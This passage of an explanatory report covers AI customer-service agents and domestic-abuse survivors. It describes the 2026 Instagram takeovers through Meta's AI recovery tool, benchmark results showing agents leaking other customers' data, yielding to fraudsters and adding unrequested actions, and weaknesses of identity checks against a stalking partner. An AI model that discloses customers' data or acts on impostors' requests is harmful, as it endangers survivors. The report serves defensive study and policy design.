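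Meta had good reasons to automate this work. It reported in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide in a year, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada. The rise in recoveries is a relative increase and could be from a low base. Quick recovery at any hour also helps a survivor whose ex-partner has taken over her account.

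Carriers and banks hold records that are useful to a stalker, such as call logs and home addresses. Researchers test agents on invented companies, and the tools they give these agents suggest what an agent at a real company might be able to do. The agent for an invented shop can change a customer's address or the delivery address of a pending order. The agent for an invented bank can change contact details and PINs, unfreeze cards and move money. These tests don't show how many real carriers or banks have given an agent such powers.

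### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

On 31 May 2026, Meta discovered that outsiders were using its AI-assisted recovery system, High Touch Support, to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes what went wrong. Locked-out users could ask the system to email a password reset link. It should have rejected any email address that didn't belong to the account, but it sent the link anyway. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

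The takeovers had begun on 17 April and affected 20,225 people, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The true number may be lower. Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password had been reset through the tool and whose account an outsider had probably entered. It told Nebraska that its figure for that state, 37, was an "upper bound" because some of those users might have reset their own passwords. SecurityWeek pointed out that the total could be too high for the same reason.

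The intruders could have seen private messages, dates of birth, phone numbers, email addresses, account activity and which other accounts were linked. Meta said it did not know what, if anything, they had looked at. For a survivor, exposed messages would probably do the most harm, since they may show who is helping her and where she is staying.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. It is unclear whether Meta has since relaunched the tool.

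Some details remain in dispute. A Meta spokesman said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem, but the next day more users reported losing their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hackers said their method failed against accounts with two-factor authentication, which is consistent with Meta's letter. But Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased app features, said that someone had taken over one of her accounts despite its two-factor authentication, according to Android Authority. Her report alone doesn't show that the intruder used the recovery tool rather than some other method.

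Worryingly, the takeovers went on for more than six weeks. Meta discovered them the same day instructions began to spread on the messaging app Telegram, and shortly after intruders defaced well-known accounts, including one from the Obama White House. That timing suggests publicity may have exposed the flaw. An abuser who wanted to read one woman's messages would have had no reason to publicize what he was doing.

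He would also have been hard to detect automatically. In March, Meta had described an AI system that stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, the recovery tool also used location as a safeguard, and attackers got round it by making their location appear to match the owner's. An abuser who lives with the survivor, or in the same town, may not need to fake a location.

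### A missing check or a gullible chatbot

Meta told Nebraska that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". Most press reports said hackers had tricked the chatbot. The first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, called the case a sign of the extreme risk of giving critical functions to an AI chatbot. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, quoted Meta's explanation but still said hackers had tricked the chatbot.

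The two versions call for different repairs. If Meta is right, the conversation hardly mattered, because an ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would have sent out the same links. The company then needs to repair the code. If hackers persuaded the chatbot to break a rule, repairing one bug is not enough, because somebody will find another way to persuade it. The company would have to train the model to resist or stop letting it make the decision.

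The press reports fit Meta's explanation fairly well. The hackers seem to have made a plain request, without an elaborate story, and got what they asked for. Nothing in the reports indicates that the model first refused, or that its instructions required it to compare the email addresses.

Still, Meta's defence is narrower than it sounds. The company gave a chatbot the power to start password resets and connected it to code that lacked the most important check. A person handling the request might have wondered why a customer wanted the link sent to an unfamiliar address, though Lee and colleagues found phone company staff who moved a number without getting a single correct answer. The AI tool apparently added no check of its own, and users who lost their accounts told 404 Media they had no way to reach a human.

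Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, expects many more such attacks because chatbots are as inclined to help as human staff and as easy to persuade. The Instagram case is weak evidence for his claim about persuasion, but tests in which a simulated customer lies to the agent provide better evidence.

### Instructed and enforced rules

A tool can enforce a rule whatever the customer types, whereas a rule that exists only in the model's instructions works only if the model follows it. A tool that sends reset links could return an error if the address the customer gives differs from the one on file. Better still, it could accept only an account name and look up the address itself, so that the model would have no way to send the link anywhere else.

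Most real systems enforce some rules in software and leave others to the agent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer service agents, does the same with its invented companies. The software rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. But the airline's baggage allowances appear only in its written policy, so the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for, and the software accepts whatever number the agent enters.

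The researchers also tested the models without the written policy. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% of airline tasks completed correctly. In the shop, where the rules were closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, apparently because it had been relying mainly on common sense there. This could be a problem for rules that protect survivors, because they often go against a helpful person's instincts. For example, a stalker who passes the identity check by posing as a customer could get her delivery address from an agent that reads it back to be helpful.

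Safeguards for confidential information need to act earlier than safeguards for account changes, before the information reaches the model. Once a tool has given the model a customer's full record, only the model's instructions prevent it from repeating the address. A safer tool for parcel enquiries would take the address the caller gives and return only whether it matches the one on file, so the model would have no stored address to reveal.

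Enforcing the rules doesn't help against coercion, or when the company's own rules favour the abuser as the account holder. A strict rule can also shut out a survivor whose ex-partner now controls the email account on file. She needs a way to reach someone with the authority to make an exception, and that process needs its own checks.

An enforced rule can also fail. Meta's system was supposed to reject unfamiliar addresses, but for six weeks it didn't. An engineer can easily test such a rule by submitting an unfamiliar address and seeing whether a link arrives. Testing an instruction to a model is much harder, because customers can phrase a request in many ways and the same model may respond differently each time.

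### How reliably agents follow a policy

Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, built a test to measure that inconsistency. It has 115 tasks at a shop and 50 at an airline. A second language model plays the customer, with a name, a goal and sometimes a mood. The agent gets the shop's or airline's policy and a set of tools. It passes a task if the business's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's replies contain any information the customer needed.

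In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its chance of passing the same shop task eight times in a row was below 25%. This second measure is called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent passes a task c times in n runs, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that passes six of eight runs has an estimated 75% chance of passing a single attempt and a 15/70, or about 21%, chance of passing four in a row.

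Security depends on this kind of consistency because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an agent refuses an abuser's request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent. After 20 attempts, he has about a 64% chance of having succeeded at least once (1 − 0.95^20). A tool that locks the account after a few failed attempts would stop him much sooner, which is another reason to enforce rules in software.

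Scores on the older tests have since risen sharply. Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the shop and airline tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. A successor, τ²-bench, added a phone company and let the simulated customer use tools too, such as the settings on their phone. By spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 99.3% on the phone company tasks and GPT-5.4 98.9%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. Because these scores are so near the maximum, the phone company test is close to useless for comparing the best models.

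Sierra introduced a harder test in March 2026. The agent works for a fictional bank and has to find the relevant rules in 698 internal documents before it acts. The average task requires information from about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks on the first try and only 9.3% on all four tries. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that the model passed only about 40% even when researchers gave it the right documents. GPT-5.5 later passed 37.4% on the first try and 20.6% on all four.

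In the newest scores on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking*, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, so even the best agent gets about half of the tasks wrong. The top score has roughly doubled since the launch, although the two companies that ran the test may have done so differently.

Sierra noticed that weaker models often complete the right steps and then add others the customer never asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a request for a new card. Most customers would find this a nuisance, but it could be dangerous for a survivor if the extra step sends a letter to her old address or an alert to a phone her ex-partner can see.

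Phone calls are harder than text for these agents. Sierra tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on calls with background noise, accents and interruptions. The agents completed 26% to 38% of the tasks, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. Identity checks were the main obstacle, because an agent that misheard one letter of a name or email address could not find the account. A survivor who whispers from the next room, or calls from a busy shelter, would presumably have the same trouble. A company might then be tempted to loosen the check for everyone.

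### What a good score leaves out

These tests measure whether an agent serves customers correctly, not whether it keeps an abuser out. The older ones check the final state of the database and whether the customer received the right information, but they don't penalise an agent for revealing too much. An agent could read a customer's home address to the wrong person and still pass, as long as it changed nothing it shouldn't have.

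The scoring also rewards inaction. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, because the correct response to some requests is to leave the database unchanged.

Another weakness is that the simulated customers tend to be more cooperative than real people, a problem that *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". *Lost in Simulation* (2026) goes further and argues that they are unreliable stand-ins for human users. An abuser determined to find his ex-partner will be much more persistent than a cooperative simulated customer.

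The shop test also shows how a service can rely on facts that a partner knows. Its agent can look up a customer by email address, or by name and zip code. If a real shop treated those details as proof of identity, even an agent that followed the policy perfectly would let an ex-partner into the account.

### Requests for other people's data

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether agents keep information confidential. The team, from the business software company Salesforce, filled two copies of its customer database with invented records, 29,101 in one and 54,569 in the other, and let the agents search all of them. Some requests were for another customer's email address, phone number or orders, and others were for internal company figures or confidential procedures. The agents were supposed to refuse every time, and a language model judged whether they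 did.

With ordinary instructions, the nine models refused between 0% and 2.9% of requests for sensitive information. When the researchers explicitly told the models to decline such requests, GPT-4o mini refused most often, declining 62.9% of requests made in a single message and 47.9% of those made in a longer conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the nine at ordinary tasks overall, refused 24.2% and 21.3%, respectively. The instruction had little effect on Llama 4 Maverick, which refused 1.7% in both settings.

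The extra caution often made agents less successful at answering ordinary customer questions. In longer conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate on these questions fell from 26.1% to 15.1%. A company that judges its agent by how many customers it satisfies would have a reason to leave the instruction out.

These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well refuse more often. The figures also combine requests for customers' data with requests for company secrets, so they don't measure how often an agent would have given away an address. But the setup itself was risky, because the agents could search every customer's records and only the model's judgement protected them. A tool that returned only the verified customer's own records would have protected everyone else's, however badly the model behaved.

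### Callers who lie

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) is a more recent test and the closest to the threat from an abuser. It uses Sierra's invented bank but replaces the honest customers with fraudsters. Pai and Xian wrote each attack by hand and had a small language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, play the caller, because models with stronger safety training often refused to play a criminal. The bank identifies a caller by matching two of four stored details, and its agent has 17 tools.

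Four models each faced 107 attacks. The best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, handled 64.5% of them safely, and the worst, gpt-oss-120b, handled 49.5% safely.

| Attacks handled safely | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over an account (9 tasks) | 8 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Extracting protected data (9) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Using a victim's personal facts (9) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
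| Manipulating a genuine customer into paying (9) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| False authority, urgency or sympathy (9) | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Linked attacks in several steps (17) | 9 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| All attacks (107) | 69 | 62 | 57 | 53 |

Among the attempts tested, the closest to an ex-partner posing as a survivor is a caller who has the victim's personal details. The agents handled only 20 of those 36 attempts safely. Pai and Xian sum up the problem as "authentication is not authorization": in these tasks, the details are enough to pass a basic identity check, but the agent has to recognise that they are not enough for a riskier request.

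A survivor acting under threat is more like the genuine customer manipulated into making a payment. The agents did even worse here, with 14 safe outcomes out of 36.

The multi-step attacks test whether the agent remembers earlier events. A request that would be fine from an ordinary customer may be unsafe from someone who has just failed the identity check three times. Human staff can miss this too, particularly if the caller hangs up and reaches somebody else. Software could keep a record of failed attempts from one call to the next, but the company has to set it up to do so.

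Finding the right policy was another difficulty. In the main results, the researchers gave the agent any relevant documents assigned to the task. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to search for the rules itself, as it would in real use, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%.

Pai and Xian rightly call their results preliminary. Each model tried each task once, so a difference of one or two tasks in a row of the table means little. An AI judge graded the conversations without a separate check of what the agent had done to the accounts, so it could miss an unsafe action. But an agent could also fail for giving the wrong reason when it passed a case to a human, so a failure doesn't always mean that the fraudster succeeded. The test had no honest customers, so it can't show how often a cautious agent would turn away a real survivor. The four models tested did not include the strongest of late 2026, which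 may do better, although Pai and Xian warn that a more capable model could also be more willing to comply with a persuasive attacker.

### No reported case of an abusive partner

No case of an abusive partner using an AI service agent against a survivor appears in Meta's notices, the press reports on the Instagram takeovers, or any of these tests. The known Instagram attackers wanted publicity or valuable account names to sell.

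This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Meta's notices give the number of affected accounts but not who entered them, so an ex-partner could be responsible for some of the 20,225. A survivor who lost her account that spring would have found her password changed, and might have assumed that her ex-partner had guessed the old one. Meta could ask affected users whether they suspect someone they know, preferably through a channel that person can't read.

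None of Pai and Xian's ten types of fraud, which include money laundering and false refund claims, has a partner as the attacker. Researchers could fill part of this gap without waiting for a real case by adding a simulated caller who knows every stored fact about the customer, shares her home address and may be the account holder himself. The test would also need a genuine survivor making the same requests, because an agent that refused both callers would get a perfect security score but leave the survivor locked out.

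## Ways of verifying a caller, tested against an intimate abuser

Identity checks test whether a caller knows something, has something, or looks or sounds like the customer. They do little to stop an abuser who is the account holder or who poses as a police officer, so the methods differ mainly in how well they stop an abuser who poses as the survivor.

All of these checks can fail when a survivor makes the call under threat. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets the login rules for US government online services. Its rules are meant to guard against stolen passwords and codes, and it acknowledges that very few technical controls can detect people who share theirs willingly. A survivor who reads out a code under threat isn't sharing it willingly, but the company's software receives the same code either way.

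### Personal facts and account PINs

Knowledge-based verification did badly even against acquaintances in the experiment by Schechter and colleagues, and a spouse has less need to guess. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a companion volume on first-time identity checks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bans using the method to verify who someone is but allows it as an extra fraud check. The method's one real advantage is that a survivor who has lost her phone and papers still knows her date of birth.

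An account PIN is a number that a customer gives staff to prove who she is. It works better than personal facts because she can change it on the day she leaves her abuser. She can also use it from any phone. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates phone companies, gives an example in its *Domestic, Family and Sexual Violence Standard Industry guidance* (2026). A survivor asks for an urgent call back on an unfamiliar number, and staff ask for the PIN to confirm who is speaking.

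An abuser may guess a victim's PIN if she uses the same one for her bank card. The bigger weakness is that a caller who has forgotten the PIN may still get through. Lee and colleagues found carriers that asked for a PIN first and then moved on to easier questions, which made the PIN almost pointless. Hints are also risky because a former partner is the person most likely to understand them. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* forbids password hints that someone can see without logging in.

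### One-time codes and the example of Emily

A one-time code protects a survivor only while the abuser can't read the messages sent to her phone or inbox. NIST classes codes sent over the phone network as a "restricted" method. A service that uses them must warn people of the risk, offer an alternative and plan for when they are no longer acceptable. It should also look for signs of a recent SIM change or number transfer before sending a code. This check could catch an abuser who has just taken over her number, but not one who picks up her phone while she is in the shower.

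The same guidance advises services to let several people register one phone, and gives the example of a family phone that receives everyone's codes. This is reasonable for households that can't afford a phone for each person, but it assumes that the people in a household can trust one another.

ACMA's guidance includes an invented customer, Emily, who tells her phone company that she is experiencing domestic violence. Verification codes for her account go to her mobile number, which the abuser can access, and she fears that he will intercept any attempt to change her settings. ACMA suggests that a specialist send the codes to a secure email address that only she can access, add a second check through a secure app or token, and put a PIN on the account. The company should also offer her a new account with no link to him.

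This plan is sensible, and the PIN is probably its strongest part. An app is no safer than text messages if it runs on the phone the abuser already uses, and he could find a token in the victim's bag. The email address protects her only if he has never known the password.

The plan also doesn't cover the hardest step, which is verifying that the caller is the survivor. In ACMA's examples, the company has already done this. But Emily can't use her codes safely, so staff have to identify her some other way. An abuser who wanted to redirect her codes could tell them the same story.

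NIST's rules would not allow part of the remedy, because they ban sending login codes by email. The ban is fair for a government website whose users are mostly threatened by strangers. But Emily's main threat is the man who can read her texts, so it is safer to send her codes to an inbox he has never seen.

### Passkeys and trusted devices

A passkey is a secret cryptographic key stored on the customer's phone or computer. She unlocks the device with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN, and the device uses the key to answer a challenge from the company's website. She never sees the key, so nobody can get her to read it out. It also won't work on a fake website, because the device ties it to the real site's address. During a phone call, a company could ask the customer to approve a request in its app the same way.

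Passkeys were designed to stop remote fraudsters, but an abusive partner may be in the same room as the victim's phone. NIST allows the PIN that unlocks a phone to unlock the passkeys on it too, so a partner who knows her PIN can use her passkey.

Some passkeys sync to the owner's other devices through a cloud account. This lets a survivor who has lost her phone still log in, but it also helps an abuser who kept a tablet that is still logged in to her cloud account. A passkey therefore protects her best on a new device with a new PIN and a new cloud account, which is a lot to arrange in the week she leaves.

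### Voice recognition and cloned voices

Voice recognition compares the caller's speech with a stored sample of the customer's voice. It would suit survivors if it were secure, because it needs no device or papers, but voice-cloning software has made it hard to rely on. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system that could convincingly imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. That doesn't show how often a clone would get past a particular bank's check.

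The amount of speech needed to clone a voice matters little for an ex-partner, who, unlike a stranger who has to find a recording, may have years of voice messages and family videos. Even if a system needed an hour of speech, an ex-partner could still use it to clone the victim's voice.

NIST bans voice comparison for logging in, though its volume on first-time identity checks oddly still lists voiceprints among the features that software may compare. For other biometrics, such as faces and fingerprints, NIST requires the service to check a physical device too and to offer an alternative that uses no biometrics. A company that accepts a voice alone, over any phone line, falls well short of that standard.

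### Documents and faces

Staff or software can compare the caller's face with the photo on an official document, in person or by live video. This is one of the better defences against an ex-partner, because he can't pass the check just by knowing the customer's personal details. NIST expects face-matching software to wrongly accept at most one in 10,000 ordinary impostors and to wrongly reject the real customer less than 5% of the time. It also requires the software to detect fakes, such as a photo held up to the camera.

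Some document checks don't include comparing the caller's face with a photo. As a fallback, Australian phone companies may ask for the numbers of two government documents and confirm them with the issuing agencies. An abuser who once booked the family's flights may have the victim's passport number. He may also have the passport itself, which would leave her unable to pass a stricter check that requires it.

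### Call-backs and delays

In a call-back, staff hang up and ring the number on the customer's file. This stops an impostor who doesn't have that phone. It also works against people who pose as the police, if staff look up the agency's number themselves. It is dangerous if the number on file is for a home the victim has left, because an abuser who answers will learn that she has contacted the company.

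Staff sometimes call back the wrong number. According to ACMA's *Variation to Enforceable Undertaking* (2026), agents at Telstra, an Australian phone company, completed some checks by calling numbers not listed as the account's contact. A call-back like that proves only that the caller can answer the phone they asked staff to ring.

The last method is to delay a change and notify the customer, so that she can object before it takes effect. It is the only one that lets a coerced survivor cancel the request once she is alone. It could also help an end user when the abuser holds the account, if the company notifies the person who uses the line as well as the person who pays for it. It cannot undo a disclosure, such as reading out the customer's address.

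The table compares the eight methods. Experiments support the rating for personal facts, while the others are judgements based on how each method works.

| Method | Abuser is the account holder | Abuser poses as the survivor | Abuser poses as an authority | Survivor without phone or papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal facts | No help | Weak: he knows them | No help | Usually passes |
| Account PIN | No help | Good if she chose it recently and the fallback is strict | No help | Passes if she remembers it |
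| One-time code | No help | Weak if he can reach her phone or inbox | No help | Fails, unless she can open her email |
| Passkey or trusted device | No help | Good if he can't unlock any of her devices | No help | Fails, unless she has a copy elsewhere |
| Voice recognition | No help | Weak: he has recordings to clone | No help | Passes |
| Document and face check | No help | Good with a live face, weak with document numbers alone | No help | Usually fails |
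| Call-back to a number on file | No help | Good if only she can answer | Good if staff look up the agency's number | Fails |
| Delay with notice | Some help if the end user is notified | Good for changes if the notice reaches only her | Too slow for real emergencies | Passes, but has to wait |

### American rules on SIM changes

Under *47 C.F.R. § 64.2010*, US carriers must "use secure methods to authenticate a customer" before moving a number to a new SIM card, but each carrier designs its own method. According to HWG's *New Rules for SIM Change and Number Port Out Requests* (2023), the requirements also apply to transfers to another carrier, to both prepaid and contract plans, and to companies that resell another carrier's service. They therefore protect the kind of prepaid account that Lee and colleagues tested.

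Carriers must also have a process for handling failed identity checks, which could stop callers who fail the PIN from trying something easier. If fraud happens, the carrier must investigate promptly and give the customer documentation of it, according to the law-firm site LexBlog. A survivor could show that document to the police or a family court, which might otherwise have only her word that someone else called.

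Carriers may not have to do all this yet. In July 2024 the FCC partly granted a request from trade associations for more time, according to American Legal Blogger's *FCC Grants Partial Waiver of SIM Swap Port Out Fraud Compliance Deadlines* (2024). It is unclear whether the FCC has since published the notice that would make the delayed rules binding. A survivor would do better to ask her carrier for an account lock than to assume the rules protect her.

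An older FCC rule requires carriers to notify customers immediately when someone changes the account password or address. The notice must not reveal the new details. If the carrier mails it to the home a victim has left, the abuser learns that she has given the company a new address, but not what it is.

### Australia's 2022 determination

Australia has more detailed rules. ACMA's *Telecommunications Service Provider (Customer Identity Authentication) Determination 2022* requires phone and internet companies to verify a caller before any "high-risk" transaction. These transactions include any that could cut off the customer's service, change or disclose her personal information, or add an authorised representative.

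The caller first gives two pieces of information, both of which can be personal facts such as a date of birth and an address. The company then needs one stronger proof. It can check that the caller has the customer's phone, send a code, use biometrics, compare the caller's live face with a photo document, or accept a cryptographic key. If none of these works, staff with fraud training can use further documents or an accredited digital identity service.

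The code message must also tell the customer that someone has started a high-risk request and explain how to object. If she objects, the company has to stop the request or immediately try to reverse it. But an abuser who has her phone receives the warning along with the code, so neither protects her.

The definition of high-risk leaves out information that appears in a bill or other correspondence, presumably so that companies can send bills without verifying the customer every month. But a copy of a bill may give away the address of a survivor in hiding.

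ACMA credits the rules with a fall in mobile number fraud. Its *Proposal to vary the Telecommunications Service Provider (Customer Identity Authentication) Determination 2022* (2024) puts the drop in reports at nearly 70% between 2021 and 2023. The rules began in the middle of that period, so they may well have helped, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from that of other changes. The figure also covers only reported fraud, which would rarely include cases where a partner uses a survivor's own phone to pass the check.

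Compliance is a separate problem. In June 2026, ACMA found that Telstra had broken the rules 28 times, despite giving a formal undertaking about them in 2024. In 15 cases, staff skipped a required check or did it wrongly. In the other 13, Telstra either failed to identify a customer at risk of fraud or identified the customer but didn't protect them properly. The findings show that a company can have the right procedures, specialist teams and training and still let callers through, but they don't give an error rate because they cover only the breaches ACMA found. Telstra has promised to audit a sample of unauthorised high-risk transactions every three months and to report on its progress to ACMA by 26 February 2027.

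ACMA's 2024 proposal would explicitly accept passkeys, allow digital ID as a main check and change how companies may use biometrics. The consumer group ACCAN (2025) asked for options that suit people in different circumstances. The consultation closed in February 2025, and in November 2026 the Federal Register of Legislation still listed the original 2022 text as the latest version.

### Too strict or too easy

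Suppose a woman leaves home at night without her phone, passport or driving licence. The next morning she borrows a phone and asks her carrier to restore her service, but she can't receive a code, answer a call-back or show a document. An hour later, her husband could have a friend make the same request with the same explanation. If the company insists on those strong checks, it locks her out, but if it accepts the story and a date of birth, it may give her husband control of her number.

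Standard fraud checks can make an abuse survivor look like the impostor. NIST recommends checking whether a phone number has recently moved to a new device, how long an email account has existed and whether a postal address is a virtual PO box. A survivor who left last week may have a new phone, a week-old email account and a PO box to keep her address private. Her husband, calling from the family home, has none of these warning signs.

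The technical alternatives don't fully avoid the problem. NIST allows account recovery through a code the customer saved in advance, a code sent to an address on file, a trusted contact or a repeat of the original identity check. A saved code is too long to guess and works without a phone, but a survivor has to have taken it with her, and her abuser could find it if she leaves it in a drawer. IDPro, an association for digital identity professionals, describes how a Reddit user who has lost the password, the backup codes and every registered device loses the account for good. Permanent loss may be acceptable for a discussion forum account, but not for the phone a survivor uses to call the police.

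Australia's determination makes an exception for customers in vulnerable circumstances, including domestic violence, who have no access to their phone or documents. Staff with fraud training who reasonably believe a caller is in this position may verify the caller with only two facts, such as a date of birth and an address. They must record why they believed the caller. They must then notify the customer, unless she is affected by domestic violence and has asked them not to.

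This exception is humane and would help the woman on the borrowed phone. But it is also the easiest part of the system for an ex-partner to abuse, because it relies on facts he knows and lets the company switch off the warning that would expose him. It depends on staff being able to tell the two callers apart, and ACMA's findings on Telstra suggest that staff struggle even with rules that require less judgment. The exception still seems better than none, but it gives too much to a caller the company has barely identified.

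### Limiting what one call can do

A company can grant requests that would do little harm if the caller turned out to be the abuser, and wait for better proof before granting the rest. NIST now encourages something like this. According to slides on NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4*, a service that makes an exception to its normal identity checks can limit what the person may access, or for how long.

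For the woman on the borrowed phone, much depends on what exactly she needs.

One of ACMA's examples is a woman whose husband had her number blocked after she left. If a customer in her position still has her phone, the company can reconnect the line to the SIM card already in it. A light check is enough, because an impostor who doesn't have the SIM card gains nothing. ACMA treats one business day as a reasonable target for urgent reconnections, which leaves little time for paperwork.

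Moving her number to a new SIM card is far riskier. If she has left her phone behind, a new number may be the best first step. Australia lets family violence organisations hand out prepaid phones without an identity check, normally for 30 days, though ACMA has allowed some companies 90. People can then reach her while the company takes more care over the old number. A similar exception in the United States would matter more if the FCC goes ahead with its plan to make prepaid carriers collect personal information. PYMNTS reports growing opposition to the plan from privacy advocates.

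Staff could withhold her call history, address and list of authorised representatives for several days after any exception, or until she has shown a document or an advocate has vouched for her. She already knows most of this information, and a stalker would want it.

A caller can learn something even from a failed check. A tool that only confirms whether an address matches the one on file is safer than one that reads it out, but a stalker who has narrowed his search to two streets could use it to find the right one. NIST requires identity services to stop people who fail a check from working out which of their details were correct. A delivery company could do the same by limiting the number of guesses and giving the same reply to every wrong one.

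An abuser may want to lock a survivor out of an account, whereas a thief gains little by locking the owner out. Security advice usually treats locking as the safe option, which makes sense against a thief. NIST argues that failing to cancel a compromised login method generally does more harm than cancelling one by mistake, and it accepts a lighter check from someone reporting a lost device. For survivors, companies should instead treat a request to suspend a line as seriously as a request to take it over, and keep emergency calls working in the meantime.

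Pai and Xian's study comes closest to testing such limits. In it, AI agents often failed to deal safely with callers who had a victim's personal details. This is evidence against relying on an agent's own judgement to apply the limits, but not against building them into the software.

### Notice to a contact she has chosen

NIST requires a service to send notice of an account recovery to every email address and phone number it has stored for notices, so that a thief who controls one of them can't hide what he has done. But if a survivor's husband still reads one of her old addresses, he can learn from the notice that she is changing her accounts. ACMA's determination lets her stop the notice, which keeps her plans private but also means she won't be warned if someone else takes over her account.

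Sending the notice only to a contact she has chosen, such as her sister's phone, would still warn her without alerting him. But the company has to decide when to trust a new contact. If a caller can name one during the same call, an impostor will name his own. If a contact counts only after 30 days, as with American carriers' rule on addresses, a woman who left yesterday can't use it. Companies could avoid much of this problem by letting customers register a contact long before they need one. A survivor planning to leave could then add one quietly, and it would look like an ordinary account setting.

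The contact's identity also has to stay hidden from the abuser. NIST requires services that support trusted contacts to let customers view and manage the list, and advises an annual reminder to review it. Both help a woman who named her husband as her contact years ago and has forgotten. But if he can log in to her account, he may learn from the list who is helping her. Services could reduce this risk by showing only part of the contact's details and requiring the account PIN to see the rest.

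ACMA recommends a related idea, letting survivors use secondary contacts or safe words in identity checks, but reports no trial of it. A phone company could run one fairly cheaply. With everyone's consent, volunteers would call as themselves without their phones, and their partners or close friends would call pretending to be them. Counting how many of each group got through would show whether a safe word or a chosen contact keeps out impostors without turning away real customers.

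## Safety flags, safe contact and transfer to a trained person

A company can verify a survivor correctly and still put her in danger, for example by calling her back while the abuser is in the room. ACMA's *Telecommunications (Domestic, Family and Sexual Violence Consumer Protections) Industry Standard 2025* (2025) sets unusually detailed rules on what Australian phone companies must do once a survivor asks for help. The full standard has applied to companies with at least 30,000 services in operation since 1 January 2026, and to smaller ones since 1 April 2026. Two urgent duties, restoring a survivor's service and never making her deal with the abuser, have applied to every company since July 2025.

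Before that, the industry had a voluntary guideline, but it is unclear how far companies followed it, according to ACMA's *Explanatory Statement* (2025). In ACMA's announcement of the rules (2025), its chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, said the regulator had seen "far too many instances" of companies failing such customers or exposing them and their children to greater danger.

### When a survivor asks for help

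Suppose a woman whose phone is on her husband's plan opens the phone company's web chat and writes that he is abusive. The company must first ask her to confirm that it is safe to communicate. If it is, the company says it can help and tells her where to find outside support organisations. If the company has a specialist team, it also tells her she can ask for a warm transfer to that team. It then asks whether she wants more help.

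If she does, she and the company agree on how and when it will contact her. After that, the company may use only the agreed method for anything to do with the abuse, unless the law requires another method or she gets in touch a different way and confirms that it is safe. In one example in ACMA's industry guidance, a woman who lives with her abuser uses an email account that she opens only at a library. She later asks the company to contact her through her financial counsellor instead.

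The rule on agreed contact covers only messages about the abuse, but a routine text saying that someone has changed the plan could expose the victim just as easily. The company must send her bills the way she asks if it can. ACMA recommends, but does not require, that the company apply her preferences across all its systems.

Next, the company finds out whether she is the account holder or an end user, asks what worries her and follows the instructions they agree on. It must at least offer her a new account with no link to the abuser, and protections such as a PIN. It may not make her describe the abuse to get help, or make her contact him. Staff may not even ask whether she would mind contacting him to speed things up, according to ACMA's industry web page *Domestic, Family and Sexual Violence Standard*.

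If a survivor holds the account and says she fears for her safety, the company may not cut off or restrict her service for the next 30 days unless she asks it to. If the company has already cut off or restricted the service and she urgently needs it back for her safety, the company must restore it the first time she raises the risk. If she has sought the company's help in the last 60 days, it must consider whether someone else ran up a debt before pursuing her for it.

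Some protections apply without the customer asking for them. Australian phone companies must leave calls to six national helplines off every customer's bill, and their web pages about abuse must have a button that instantly switches to an unrelated site. ACMA wrote the six helpline numbers into the standard, while the American rule on hotline calls depends on a national database. Listing the numbers got the Australian rule working sooner, but a call to a local shelter can still appear on the bill.

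### Who the standard leaves out

Most of these duties apply only to a customer or end user "who identifies as someone who is, or may be, experiencing" domestic and family violence, so the person has to mention at least the possibility of violence.

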